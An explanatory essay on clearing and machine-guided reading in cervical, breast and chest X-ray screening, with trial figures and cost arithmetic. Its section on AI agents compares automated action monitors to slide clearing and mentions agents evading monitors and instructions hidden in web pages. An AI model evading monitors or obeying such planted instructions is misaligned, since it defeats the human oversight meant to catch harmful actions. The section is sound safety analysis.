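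A reader who reports the usual share of abnormal slides may still be picking the wrong ones. Supervisors can compare the reader's results with the pathologist's final diagnoses, but this mostly covers slides the reader flagged. They can find missed abnormalities only through rescreening, look-backs and tests using slides whose diagnosis is already known.

### Rereading slides after a cancer

The most serious audits start with women who developed cancer after a normal report. For the Polish audit described earlier, Macios and colleagues matched about 3.06 million smears from 2010–2013 with the national cancer registry. They could analyse only 374 of the 613 normal results followed by cancer, partly because some laboratories had legally destroyed their slides and one refused to send any.

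When three experts reread these slides blind, mixed with 866 others, at least two found abnormal cells on 204, and all three did on 127. At least two saw high-grade changes on 159. But of the 830 comparison slides that had been reported as normal, the experts also called 198 abnormal, including 102 they called high grade.

The comparison slides allow a rough correction. If the experts wrongly call 23.9% of normal slides abnormal and recognise every truly abnormal one, the true share p satisfies

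0.546 = p + 0.239 × (1 − p)

which gives p ≈ 0.40, or about 150 of the 374 slides. The estimate may be a little low, since some comparison slides were probably abnormal and the experts probably missed a few of the others. Even so, it is well below 204, and without the comparison slides nobody would have known to correct the figure.

#### Hindsight and the CervicalCheck dispute

When a reviewer knows that a woman developed cancer, hindsight bias makes any miss on her old slide look more avoidable than it was. The first reader had a few minutes and good reason to expect a normal slide. The reviewer expects to find something, can keep searching until it turns up, and may see cancer in a cell that would otherwise look merely irritated.

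The problem became a national dispute in Ireland in 2018, when it emerged that the screening programme, CervicalCheck, had not told many women with cervical cancer that its reviewers had disagreed with the original results from their earlier slides. An expert panel from Britain's Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists later examined the screening histories. According to Macios and colleagues, the panel's reviewers knew that the women had cancer, and they disagreed with 88 of 196 normal reports (44.9%).

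The dispute involved two easily confused questions: whether the programme should have told the women, and whether a competent reader would have reported the slides as abnormal. Hindsight bias doesn't excuse failing to tell a woman what a review found, but it does matter for the second question. The figure of 88 is not enough to answer that question, because an unblinded review doesn't show how often the same reviewers would have changed a healthy woman's result.

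The blinded Polish experts changed more results than the Irish panel did, but this does not show that hindsight made little difference. Unblinded British audits also had lower figures than the Polish study, 36.8% for 2007–2010 and 41.1% to 45.9% for 2013–2016, depending on age. Macios and colleagues took the contrast as a sign that the original Polish readings were poor. That may be true, but the Polish experts knew the purpose of the study, and about three in ten of the slides came from women who developed cancer. A reader who has just called one slide abnormal may also be more likely to call the next one abnormal.

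A better review would hide a few of the disputed slides among many more ordinary ones and have, say, ten working cytotechnologists read them all at their normal pace. If nine flag a slide, the original reader made a serious mistake, but if only two do, most competent readers would have missed it too. The same test would be fair to a machine, because if only two of the ten flag a slide that the machine cleared, having a person read it would probably not have helped the woman.

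The choice of reviewers also matters. The Polish programme chose its three experts for their reputation, and their agreement on the comparison slides was barely better than chance (a kappa of 0.14). For the next round, the programme chose reviewers by their results on a standard set of slides.

### Faults that appear in service

Some faults are in the instructions rather than the machine. The original rule for counting guided slides was one, and nothing on a reader's screen would have shown it. To correct it, the FDA made the manufacturers revise their labelling and send bulletins to customers (Faison, 2012).

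The Welsh calibration problem is a clearer case of a machine's performance changing in use. The rapid check of every cleared slide revealed it, but an engineer's check would not have, because the instrument was working to specification. If FocalPoint had cleared about 3,400 slides by then and the laboratories had instead fully reread a random 10% of them, the sample would have included, on average, about one of the 11 high-grade slides. If the reader caught 80% of the high-grade slides in the sample, the reread would have had about a 40% chance of finding none.

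A laboratory that cannot look at every cleared slide can at least track the machine's scores from week to week. If the share of slides below the clearing threshold rises, or high-grade slides start to score closer to that threshold, staff should stop clearing slides until they know why. Reports to FDA are too slow to catch these changes, because someone has to discover a miss before reporting it, and that may take years with a cleared slide.

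## Retesting when the algorithm or the patients change

A slide-reading machine can keep working as it did in its approval trial and still become unsafe. The trial tested one version of the software on one kind of slide from one group of women, and the results may not hold if any of these changes. A laboratory knows when it installs new software or buys different slides, but it can easily overlook a change in the women it screens, because the machine keeps running and passes all its own checks.

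Results can differ between settings even when the software stays the same. The model in *Deep learning enabled liquid-based cytology model for cervical precancer and cancer detection* was no better than senior cytopathologists in community screening, but it was 9% more sensitive than cytopathologists in a study where several people read the same slides. Both the women and the readers differed between the two settings, so it is hard to know which mattered more.

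### New software or a new kind of slide

FDA authorised version 1.0.16.0 of the network in Hologic's Genius system on the basis that it stays locked. This keeps the trial results relevant, because laboratories use the same network that Hologic tested. But any weakness in the network also remains until Hologic releases a new version.

The authorisation also requires laboratories to prepare slides on one of three ThinPrep processors, use the ThinPrep stain and scan the slides on Hologic's imager. A different stain or scanner would give the locked network different images, which could change its selections as much as new software would.

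Under US rules for class II devices, a company needs new FDA clearance for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Retraining the network would almost certainly require clearance, while a routine security patch usually would not. A company can also ask FDA to approve in advance a plan that describes the intended changes, the tests and the required results. Patches still need some testing, and Hologic gave FDA a plan for validating updates and patches throughout the life of the device.

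A new kind of slide can require a new approval even when the disease and the machine's purpose stay the same, as happened with AutoPap. The FDA first approved it for conventional smears and later issued a separate approval for AutoCyte Prep, the liquid-based slides now sold as SurePath. The approval statement, reproduced on PubAnnotation, sets the same limits on clearing, second readings and high-risk slides for both types. Cells are less crowded on liquid-based slides, so the same woman's cells could get a different score on each type. If the threshold for clearing is fixed, that difference could determine whether anyone looks at her slide.

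Small changes to an image can also alter a network's score. Lahrmann, Keil and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Closing the Automation Gap* with Cytoreader, a system that reads specially stained slides from HPV-positive women. They rotated, flipped, brightened, darkened, blurred or sharpened 100 small images. The older version's scores for a single image varied by 28 percentage points on average. The newer version makes 57 altered copies of each suspicious image, scores every copy with 30 networks and averages the 1,710 results. This reduced the variation to about 7 points. These artificial changes are a useful first test, but a new scanner may alter images in other ways.

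A laboratory that has kept its scans can test new software with little extra work by running it on them. Suppose it has 300 scans from women with confirmed CIN2+, and both the old and new versions show abnormal cells on 297 of them. Although the totals match, the new version may have missed three that the old one caught. Staff should look at those three, especially if they have something in common, such as very small cells. Old scans can't be used to test a new scanner or stain. The laboratory can test a scanner by rescanning the glass slides, and a stain by making two slides from the same vial and using the old stain on one and the new stain on the other.

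### The HPV test as the first sorter

In HPV-first screening, an automated test detects the virus's genetic material in the sample, and laboratories read slides for only some or all of the women who test positive. Australia and the Netherlands switched their national programmes to this approach in 2017, England in 2019 and New Zealand in 2023. England is also introducing HPV self-testing, which IBMS welcomes as a way to increase participation. A woman who tests positive on a self-taken sample needs a clinician to collect cells for a slide.

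As of 2026, the American Cancer Society prefers an HPV test every five years from age 25. Federal guidelines for insurance coverage, updated in January 2026, also list HPV testing as the preferred method for women aged 30 to 65, but recommend a Pap slide every three years for women in their twenties. An American laboratory may therefore receive routine screening slides and slides from HPV-positive women on the same day.

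The FDA approved the first HPV test for use on its own in April 2014, largely because of Roche's ATHENA study. The FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2014) compares two strategies in 40,944 women aged 25 or older. Under the HPV-first strategy, women with HPV 16 or 18, the most dangerous types, went straight to colposcopy, and women with any of 12 other high-risk types went only if their slide was abnormal. Under the slide-only strategy, every woman with an abnormal slide went to colposcopy.

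| Per 10,000 women | HPV first | Slides only |
|---|---|---|
| Slides read | 760 | 10,000 |
| Colposcopies | 461 | 639 |
| CIN3 or worse found | 57 | 41 |
| Sensitivity for CIN3 or worse | 58.3% | 42.6% |

Both sensitivities look low partly because the researchers also offered colposcopy to a random sample of women with two normal results, then used the findings to estimate how much disease there was in that whole group. Few studies of slide reading do this. The estimates are imprecise, but the difference of 15.6 points (95% interval 10.3 to 22.2) clearly favours the HPV test.

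The HPV test therefore does much of what FocalPoint's clearing function did, on a larger scale. In ATHENA, it would have removed about 90% of women from slide reading, whereas FocalPoint could clear at most 25% of slides. About 0.27% of the HPV-negative women had CIN3 or worse, compared with 0.59% of women with normal slides. On this evidence, HPV-first programmes were right to stop having someone look at most women's cells, even though many people might expect it.

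A much larger share of the remaining slides look abnormal. In ATHENA, readers who did not know the HPV results called 6.4% of all slides abnormal. They called 23% abnormal among women with the 12 other HPV types, whose slides people would read under the HPV-first strategy, and 26% among all HPV-positive women.

The share of abnormal slides also depends on which HPV test is used to select the samples. *Cervical Cytology and HPV16/18/45 mRNA Co-Testing* (Richardsen, 2026) analysed 116,217 Norwegian samples that had both a slide reading and a test for signs of active infection with three HPV types. Overall, 12.2% of the slides were abnormal, compared with about 72% among the 3.9% of samples that tested positive for HPV. CIN3 or worse was later found after 13.0% of normal slides with a positive HPV test and 0.2% of those with a negative one. A normal reading is therefore much less reassuring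 when the HPV test is positive, whether a person or a machine read the slide.

### What clearing hides among HPV-positive women

The effect on cleared slides follows from the MAVARIC figures. FocalPoint cleared 3.1% of the slides from women with detected CIN2+ and, by calculation, about 22.3% of the slides from everyone else. If p is the share of women with CIN2+, the share of cleared slides that hide disease is

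0.031p / (0.031p + 0.223(1 − p))

The table compares ordinary screening with an illustrative group of HPV-positive women, 15% of whom have CIN2+. The groups differ in size so that each contains the same number of women with disease.

| | Ordinary screening | HPV-positive women |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Share with CIN2+ | 1.5% | 15% |
| Women with CIN2+ | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Slides cleared | About 22,000 | About 1,940 |
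| Cleared slides hiding CIN2+ | About 46 | About 46 |
| Share of cleared slides hiding CIN2+ | 0.21% | 2.4% |

The machine misses the same number of women in both groups, but it saves far less work in the HPV-positive group. For each missed case, a laboratory avoids reading about 470 slides in ordinary screening but only about 42 among HPV-positive women.

The 15% is higher than the rates in ATHENA, where 10.5% of all HPV-positive women and 7.1% of those with the 12 other types had CIN2+. At those rates, 1.6% and 1.0% of cleared slides would come from women with disease, still five to eight times the figure for ordinary screening.

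The calculation also assumes that in both groups the machine clears 3.1% of slides from women with disease and 22.3% of slides from healthy women, which needs testing. Healthy women with HPV often have mild cell changes, so the machine would probably clear fewer of their slides. It might also clear more than 3.1% of the slides from women with disease. Most of the cases among FocalPoint's cleared slides in MAVARIC came from outside routine screening, and in Wales high-grade slides fell below the threshold after two laboratories received more of them than usual.

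The US approval may not allow the machine to clear these slides, because an earlier HPV diagnosis is one of the published examples of high risk. If a laboratory treats every HPV-positive woman as high risk, the machine cannot clear any slides in an HPV-first programme.

Guided reading depends less on how common disease is, because the machine only ranks cells within a slide. But guided reading saves less time under HPV-first screening. The American Society of Cytopathology recommends that readers fully review at least twice as many slides as they report as abnormal. If 23% are abnormal, readers should fully review at least 46%. At 46%, the average machine-guided slide counts as 0.96 of a manual one, so the legal limit would allow a reader only about 104 slides a day. With Genius the limit could stay near 200, because readers can usually diagnose an abnormal case on the screen.

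### Readers who know a woman has HPV

In an HPV-first programme, readers know that almost every slide comes from a woman with the virus. To see whether this knowledge affects their readings, ATHENA's laboratories reread some slides after telling the cytotechnologists each woman's HPV result. The table shows FDA's figures for 976 slides from women with the 12 other types.

| Slides called abnormal | HPV result unknown | HPV result known |
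|---|---|---|
| 161 women with CIN2+ | 43.5% | 56.5% |
| 815 women without CIN2+ | 20.4% | 26.5% |

When readers knew the HPV result, they called 1.3 times as many slides abnormal in both groups. FDA estimated that this would raise colposcopies from 461 to 514 per 10,000 women screened and CIN2+ cases found from 81 to 88. The 53 extra colposcopies seem worthwhile because they would find seven cases, or 13%, close to the 14% risk among women with these HPV types whose slides readers had originally called abnormal. When readers simply become more suspicious, the extra referrals usually find less disease than the original ones, so knowing the HPV result may have led these readers to look more carefully.

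The rereading can't prove this, because it always came second and about a quarter of all reread slides came from women with CIN2+, so readers may have noticed how many were abnormal. The effect could also fade in routine work. A positive HPV result stands out when most women are negative, but after months of reading only HPV-positive slides, a cytotechnologist may stop thinking about it.

Knowing the HPV result changes the reader's judgement but not the gallery, because Genius doesn't receive the result. A reader who expects disease might raise many false alarms when shown 30 of the most suspicious cells on a normal slide. Laboratories should therefore test a gallery on HPV-positive slides with readers who know the result, as they will in practice. The approval trial included many abnormal slides, but that alone doesn't reproduce the effect of knowing that a woman has the virus.

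### AI for HPV-positive women

Recent British research on AI-assisted reading in HPV-first screening has focused more on staff time than on missed disease. IBMS (2026) reports that a modelling study in *BMJ Open*, led by its vice president, Allan Wilson, estimated that the technology would cut the time staff spend reviewing and reporting slides by 69%. IBMS wants the health service to begin controlled use, with independent evaluation in different laboratories. That seems sensible, because a model of staff time can't show whether readers would miss more CIN2+.

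The 2025 review *Research progress of artificial intelligence in the early screening, diagnosis, precise treatment* describes a 2020 study by Bao and colleagues that did measure accuracy. In that study, AI-assisted reading of slides from HPV-positive women reduced false alarms without losing sensitivity. This is encouraging, but it concerns an older system.

Another approach is to change the stain to dual stain, which colours two proteins, p16 and Ki-67. Cells with both are suspicious because p16 normally stops a cell from dividing, while Ki-67 is present in dividing cells. Harper and Huh (2025), in *p16/ki‐67 dual stain triage of individuals positive for HPV*, report that dual stain is more sensitive than ordinary slide reading and that the FDA has approved it for women with a positive HPV test. Clarke (2024), in *Recommendations for Use of p16/Ki67 Dual Stain*, explains that a US guidelines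 committee issued recommendations for its use in 2024, based on the risk of CIN3 or worse after each result.

People still have to look for the double-stained cells, a task that Cytoreader automates. In a 2025 paper, Lahrmann and colleagues tested its second version on 3,095 HPV-positive women in California, 218 of whom had CIN3 or worse. The table scales their results to 1,000 such women, about 70 of whom would have CIN3 or worse.

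| Method | Sensitivity / specificity | Cases found, of 70 | False alarms, of 930 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pap slide, read by people | 85.8% / 41.9% | 60 | 540 |
| Dual stain, read by people | 89.9% / 52.6% | 63 | 441 |
| Dual stain, read by Cytoreader | 87.2% / 57.8% | 61 | 392 |

Most of the improvement over Pap slides comes from the stain. Cytoreader reduced false alarms further but found about six fewer of the 218 cases than people reading slides with the same stain, though that difference could be due to chance. Lahrmann and colleagues compared several settings on the test slides and highlighted the best one, which may make the results look slightly too good.

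Their 2026 study in *NEJM AI* avoided that problem by locking the system before testing it. Xi (2026), in *An artificial intelligence system for human papillomavirus-positive dual stain cervical cancer screening*, describes the study as retrospective, meaning that the system read slides from women who had already been screened. The researchers trained the new version, Cytoreader-Fusion, on 1,919 cases and tested it on 9,006 others in four groups. Yesil (2026), in *AI Automates Cervical Cancer Triage Across Screening Platforms*, gives its sensitivity for CIN3 or worse as 88.3% and its specificity as 54.4%.

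If a laboratory let this system clear slides without a human reader, the system would call about 514 of the same 1,000 women negative, and eight of those would have CIN3 or worse (1.6%). People reading the dual stain would call 496 negative, and about seven of those would have CIN3 or worse (1.4%). The machine's extra risk looks small, but the risk in either group is high enough that women with a negative result still need follow-up.

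#### Moving between slides and scanners

The first version of Cytoreader needed separate networks for ThinPrep and SurePath slides. The latest uses one network for both, and Yesil reports that it performed consistently across "distinct imaging environments" without retraining or a new threshold. If those environments included different scanners, this is an advance on older machines, which work only with particular equipment.

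Overall sensitivity can still be high when sensitivity on one scanner is poor. In an invented example, 1,000 women have CIN3 or worse. Slides from 900 of them are scanned on one scanner model, with a sensitivity of 90%, and slides from the other 100 on a second model, with a sensitivity of 73%. The overall sensitivity is 88.3%. A laboratory that owns the second scanner should ask for separate results for it or run its own test. It should do so even if the network was used "without retraining", which means only that the developers did not have to change the network.

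### Fewer abnormalities in vaccinated women

HPV vaccines protect against types 16 and 18, which cause most cervical cancers. In ATHENA, women with these types made up 2.9% of participants but had about 44% of the cases of CIN3 or worse. As vaccinated women replace older women in screening, laboratories should see fewer serious abnormalities.

As vaccination makes disease rarer, each cleared slide should be safer. If the share of women with CIN2+ fell from 1.5% to 0.5% and the machine's clearing rates stayed the same, the share of cleared slides with missed disease would fall from 0.21% to 0.07%. But cytologists would also see fewer abnormal slides, and in the Boston experiment they were more likely to miss abnormal cells when these were rare, so a laboratory can't assume that its cytologists will be as sensitive as they were before vaccination.

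HPV-first screening offsets part of this change by concentrating the remaining disease in fewer slides. If vaccination removed every woman with HPV 16 or 18 from ATHENA and changed nothing else, the number of HPV-positive women with CIN2+ would fall by about half. Their share of all HPV-positive women would fall only from 10.5% to 7.1%, because there would also be fewer HPV-positive women. In a programme that already sends women with types 16 and 18 straight to colposcopy, the mix of slides might hardly change.

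The remaining disease would also be less serious on average. About three quarters of the CIN2+ in women with types 16 or 18 was CIN3 or worse, against just over half in women with other types. So two systems could have the same sensitivity for CIN2+ before and after vaccination but prevent different amounts of cancer. Laboratories should report CIN3 or worse separately.

Direct evidence from vaccinated women is scarce. In a 2020 study of the first Cytoreader, researchers reported excellent performance in a "simulated fully vaccinated population", as quoted in Healthcare IT News' *Researchers test AI algorithm for cervical cancer screening*. A simulation that removes vaccine-type infections from old data can't show how attentively people will read slides when abnormal ones become rarer.

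Vaccination also makes retesting slower. A random sample of cleared slides must contain about 1,400 slides to have a 95% chance of including at least one with disease if 0.21% of cleared slides are diseased, and about 4,300 if only 0.07% are. Few laboratories could read that many every time the software changes, so they would need to share a collection of slides from vaccinated women with confirmed disease.

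## Deciding whether the same arrangement suits another field

Conditions in cervical screening suit machines unusually well. Before copying guided reading or clearing in another field, a planner should check which of those conditions also exist there.

| Question | In cervical screening | What the planner needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Is the target rare? | About 1.5% of women in the British trial had detectable CIN2+ | How often the target occurs among the cases the machine would clear |
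| Does the problem develop slowly enough for the next check to catch a miss? | Usually, since infection takes 10 years or more to become cancer | What share of misses cause harm before the next check |
| Does the truth become known later? | Often, from biopsies and cancer registries | Who would learn of a miss, and after how long |
| Are the inputs standardised? | Yes, with one company's vials, stain and scanner | What can change without anyone telling the service |
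| Is anyone shaping the input to get past the machine? | No | Who would gain from a miss, and whether they can try again |
| Can people reread the unread cases? | Yes, laboratories keep the slides for years | How long the service keeps the originals |
| Do people and the machine make different mistakes? | Partly | How many of the machine's misses a person would catch |

When the target is rare, leaving a case unread is safer, but misses are harder to count, as they are among vaccinated women. Letting a machine clear cases without human review requires stronger evidence than using it to guide a human reader, because a person who sees part of every case may at least notice that the images have become blurred or that the patients have changed.

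### Breast screening

In most European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram (breast X-ray). The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI could decide which mammograms need a second reader. From April 2021 to December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to AI-supported reading. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score. One radiologist read the low-risk mammograms and two read the high-risk ones. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

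The final results come from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026). The detection rates come from an earlier analysis that Sánchez (2026) summarises in *Augmentation or erosion?*

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
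| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The number of readings fell by 44%, which implies that about 12% of mammograms in the AI group still went to two radiologists.

Interval cancers, the trial's best measure of harmful misses, are those diagnosed after a normal screen and before the next one, or within two years of a woman's last screen. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) reports a 12% reduction, but that rests on 82 cases with AI support against 93 without and could easily be chance (p = 0.41). The trial does show that AI support is unlikely to have increased interval cancers by much. The 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, just inside the 20% margin that the researchers had set beforehand.

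The gain in sensitivity is harder to interpret. Radiologists found 76 more cancers at screening in the AI group (338 against 262), yet that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the extra cancers would therefore not have been diagnosed within two years without AI. Some would have been diagnosed later, and others might never have harmed anyone. Sánchez notes that none of the trial's analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths.

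Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that many Swedish regions have started using AI-supported reading. MASAI is good evidence for replacing two readers with one on most mammograms, but not for removing the remaining reader. Gommers told ecancer that the study "does not support replacing healthcare professionals with AI".

#### Mammograms that nobody reads

A Spanish study did leave mammograms unread. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that Elías-Cabot and colleagues, in a study of 31,301 women, compared standard double reading with a strategy in which the software's low-risk cases counted as normal and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. The strategy cut the radiologists' workload by 63.6%. Cancers found rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women, and the share of women called back for more tests rose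 from 4.8% to 5.5%. For every 10,000 women, the strategy found 10 more cancers and recalled 70 more women. As in the AutoPap trial, it could have missed cancers among the unread cases even though it found more overall.

In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara announced a CE mark, which permits sale in the EU, for software that reports clearly normal screening mammograms without a radiologist. At least one radiologist must still read each of the rest. Constantin (2026), in *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI*, points out that the company's main study tested a different mode. That study, described by MedTech Dive, compared ordinary double reading with AI-supported double reading in more than 460,000 women. A programme can't use it to work out how many cancers would be on the mammograms nobody reads.

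Vara argues that continuous monitoring makes clearing safe. Its system tracks equipment, cancer detection and recall rates at each site, and returns the site to full reading if they move outside set limits. Such monitoring might have caught the Welsh calibration problem sooner, but it is much better at detecting large failures than small ones. A site that normally finds 60 cancers a year could find from about 45 to 75 by chance. If clearing caused it to miss three, the loss would not show in its detection rate.

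A return to full reading also requires radiologists who have the time and have kept up their skill at reading without AI. Sánchez describes a colonoscopy study in which doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of examinations before their clinics adopted AI and 22.4% afterwards. This was a single before-and-after comparison, so something else may have caused the fall. Even so, a programme that relies on people as its fallback should test their unaided skill.

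In *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 26 studies and concluded that the evidence supports using AI as a second reader and to sort cases, but not to replace the radiologist. They thought the average accuracy could not predict results in a new programme because accuracy varied so much between studies. Their search ended before MASAI's interval-cancer results came out, but those results don't weaken their objection to letting AI clear mammograms alone, since a radiologist read every mammogram in the trial.

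Breast screening otherwise meets most of the conditions. Cancer is rare among the women screened, programmes can store the images, and they often learn within a couple of years whether a reading was right. They learn this soon because some breast cancers grow fast, which also makes it less safe than in cervical screening to rely on the next screen to catch what this one missed.

### Normal chest X-rays

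Chest X-rays meet fewer of the conditions. Many of the patients have symptoms, and no programme will automatically invite them back. But the pressure to automate is strong. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 330,000 X-rays in the UK have waited more than 30 days for a report.

The best recent evidence comes from *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs* (Storey, Chung and colleagues, 2026), which reports a year-long silent trial at five British hospital sites. The software scored X-rays in the background without affecting anyone's care. It called 12,422 of 63,083 X-rays (20%) normal. Experts reviewed those where the radiologist's report disagreed and found 31 clinically significant misses.

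Storey and colleagues give the miss rate as 0.05%, which is 31 misses divided by all 63,083 X-rays, most of which would still have gone to a radiologist. Among the X-rays the software called normal, the rate is 0.25%, or one in 400, and this is the rate that matters to a patient whose X-ray nobody reads. AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting* describes a British study of another product, Oxipit's ChestLink, with 15 significant misses among 9,821 X-rays, or about one in 650. The two studies may have defined "significant" differently, so the lower rate doesn't show that ChestLink is safer. Neither count includes disease that both the software and the original reader missed.

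One miss in 400 is close to the rate of CIN2+ among cleared slides in the British cervical trial. But a woman with missed CIN2 will usually have another test while it is still treatable, whereas a patient with a missed lung tumour may not have another X-ray until their symptoms get worse.

Abnormal findings aren't rare in hospitals, either. Storey and colleagues' percentages imply that radiologists found something abnormal on nearly half of the X-rays. In preventive check-ups the share is between 1% and 20%, according to *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*. To reach 97% sensitivity in the hospitals, the software had to flag 80% of X-rays as abnormal, so it could clear only 20%. *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists' workload* estimates that AI could reduce chest X-ray reporting by 15%. The time spent on reporting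 may fall by less than that, because a plainly normal X-ray is presumably quick to report.

It is also unclear what "normal" should mean. Nash and colleagues note that studies define it differently, and that a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may need a CT scan even if the X-ray is normal. A radiologist who has read the doctor's request can recommend the scan, but software that receives only the image lacks the information to do so.

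#### What the law allows

Oxipit has a CE mark for autonomous reporting of chest X-rays with no abnormality. Such reporting is illegal in the UK because the radiation regulations require a human to sign off each report. Nash and colleagues would like the regulations changed once regulators have agreed on safety standards. They also want radiologists to reread a random selection of the X-rays that AI calls normal, since the usual audits of disagreements between readers don't work without a human reader. Patients may need more persuading, since 80% of respondents in a survey cited by Nash and colleagues supported AI in radiology but only 5% supported autonomous AI.

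Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026) describes First Read, an Aidoc product that drafts preliminary chest X-ray reports. Breakthrough designation gives a company closer contact with the US FDA during development, but it isn't permission to sell.

At a debate covered by RSNA, a radiology society, the researcher Hong argued against autonomous reading. She had compared four generative models and found that between 28% and 67% of their output was acceptable, while between 5% and 55% contained invented content. These results are a strong argument against sending out AI-written reports unread, but a weaker one against software that only separates normal X-rays from the rest. Her other objection, that no legal framework settles who is responsible for a miss, applies to both.

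For now, the silent trial better supports moving the X-rays that look normal to the back of the queue, a more modest use that Storey and colleagues also suggest. Patients with abnormal X-rays would get their reports sooner, and a person would still read the others, although the 31 patients with significant misses would wait longer.

### Actions of AI agents

An AI agent is software that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as editing files or sending messages. Agents can take far more actions than people can read, so developers often have an automated monitor score the actions and send the suspicious ones to a person. People call this human review, but the monitor clears every action below its threshold without a person seeing it. The closest match in cervical screening is therefore FocalPoint's "no further review" rather than guided reading.

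The main reasons to copy the arrangement are practical. Nobody could read everything, and a monitor at least directs people to the worst-looking actions. Logs are also easier to store than slides, so a developer can keep complete logs and run a better monitor over them later. But several of the conditions that made clearing defensible in cervical screening are missing.

The monitor and the agent may be similar models trained on similar data, so the monitor may overlook the same things the agent gets wrong. A human check doesn't fully solve this. Sánchez describes experiments in which doctors' accuracy fell sharply when the AI's suggestion was wrong, even if they had been trained in AI literacy. Suppose a monitor misses 10% of harmful actions and a person who reads everything misses 20%. If their mistakes are independent, 2% of harmful actions get past both. If the person overlooks 80% of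 the actions the monitor missed, 8% get past both.

The inputs aren't stable either. A laboratory can keep the same stain for years, but AI developers replace models every few months and give them new tools and tasks, so a monitor's measured miss rate can be out of date within weeks.

Some inputs may also be shaped to get past the monitor, whereas abnormal cells don't change their appearance in response to a threshold. An outsider can hide instructions in a web page that the agent reads, and some AI models have evaded monitors in published tests. If a monitor stops 99% of attempts and someone can make 100 different ones, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%.

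A missed precancer can lead to a diagnosis that someone traces back to the slide, but nobody may ever connect a subtle flaw in a program with the agent that wrote it. Rereading a random sample helps less when harm is very rare. If one unread action in 10,000 is harmful, a random sample of 3,000 has a 74% chance of containing none, and the reviewer may not recognise one if it is there. Developers can plant harmful actions and count how many the monitor catches, as laboratories can with known abnormal slides, but planted actions may be easier to spot than real ones.

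Some harm is also immediate, and no later check can undo a payment or recover a deleted file that has no backup. A person should approve such actions beforehand, whatever score the monitor gives them. Letting the monitor clear actions is easier to defend when the developer can reverse them, provided that people also read a random sample of those cleared.

### A worked choice

A hypothetical screening service scans 100,000 people a year, 1,000 of whom have a serious disease. A full reading costs £6 per scan, and readers find 800 of the 1,000 cases. A machine costing £30,000 a year could guide the readers, which would cut the cost of a reading to £3.50, but they would miss 20 of the 800 cases they would otherwise find. Alternatively, the machine could clear the 25,000 lowest-scoring scans without anyone reading them. Those scans would include 10 people with the disease, five of whom readers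 would have found. The number of false alarms is the same in all three options.

The cost of a miss depends on how fast the disease progresses. A missed case costs £2,000 if the next screen catches it in time and £47,000 if it doesn't. The next screen catches 60% of missed cases in time, so the average cost is £20,000.

| | Full reading | Guided reading | Clearing a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease found | 800 | 780 | 795 |
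| Reading | £600,000 | £350,000 | £450,000 |
| Machine | £0 | £30,000 | £30,000 |
| Additional misses | £0 | £400,000 | £100,000 |
| Total | £600,000 | £780,000 | £580,000 |

Clearing is cheapest here, although guided reading saves more of the readers' time. The cheapest arrangement depends on the cost of a miss. It is guided reading below about £6,700, clearing between that and £24,000, and full reading above that. If the disease progressed faster and the next screen caught only 20% of misses in time, the average miss would cost £38,000 and the service should keep reading every scan in full.

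The advantage of clearing is only £20,000, and it depends on the estimate that readers would have found just five cases among the scans cleared. The service can check this estimate with a silent year, in which the machine marks the scans it would clear and people read them all anyway. If they find five cases among the 25,000, the true average could still be from about two to twelve a year. Clearing would cost £520,000 in total at two cases a year and £720,000 at twelve.

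The silent year would also show where those five cases fall in the ranking. If four are among the 10,000 highest-scoring scans of the 25,000, reading those 10,000 costs £60,000 and avoids £80,000 in misses. The service should then plan to clear only the other 15,000, for a total cost of £560,000. Because the service would have chosen that threshold after seeing the results, it should test the threshold on another year's scans before leaving any unread.
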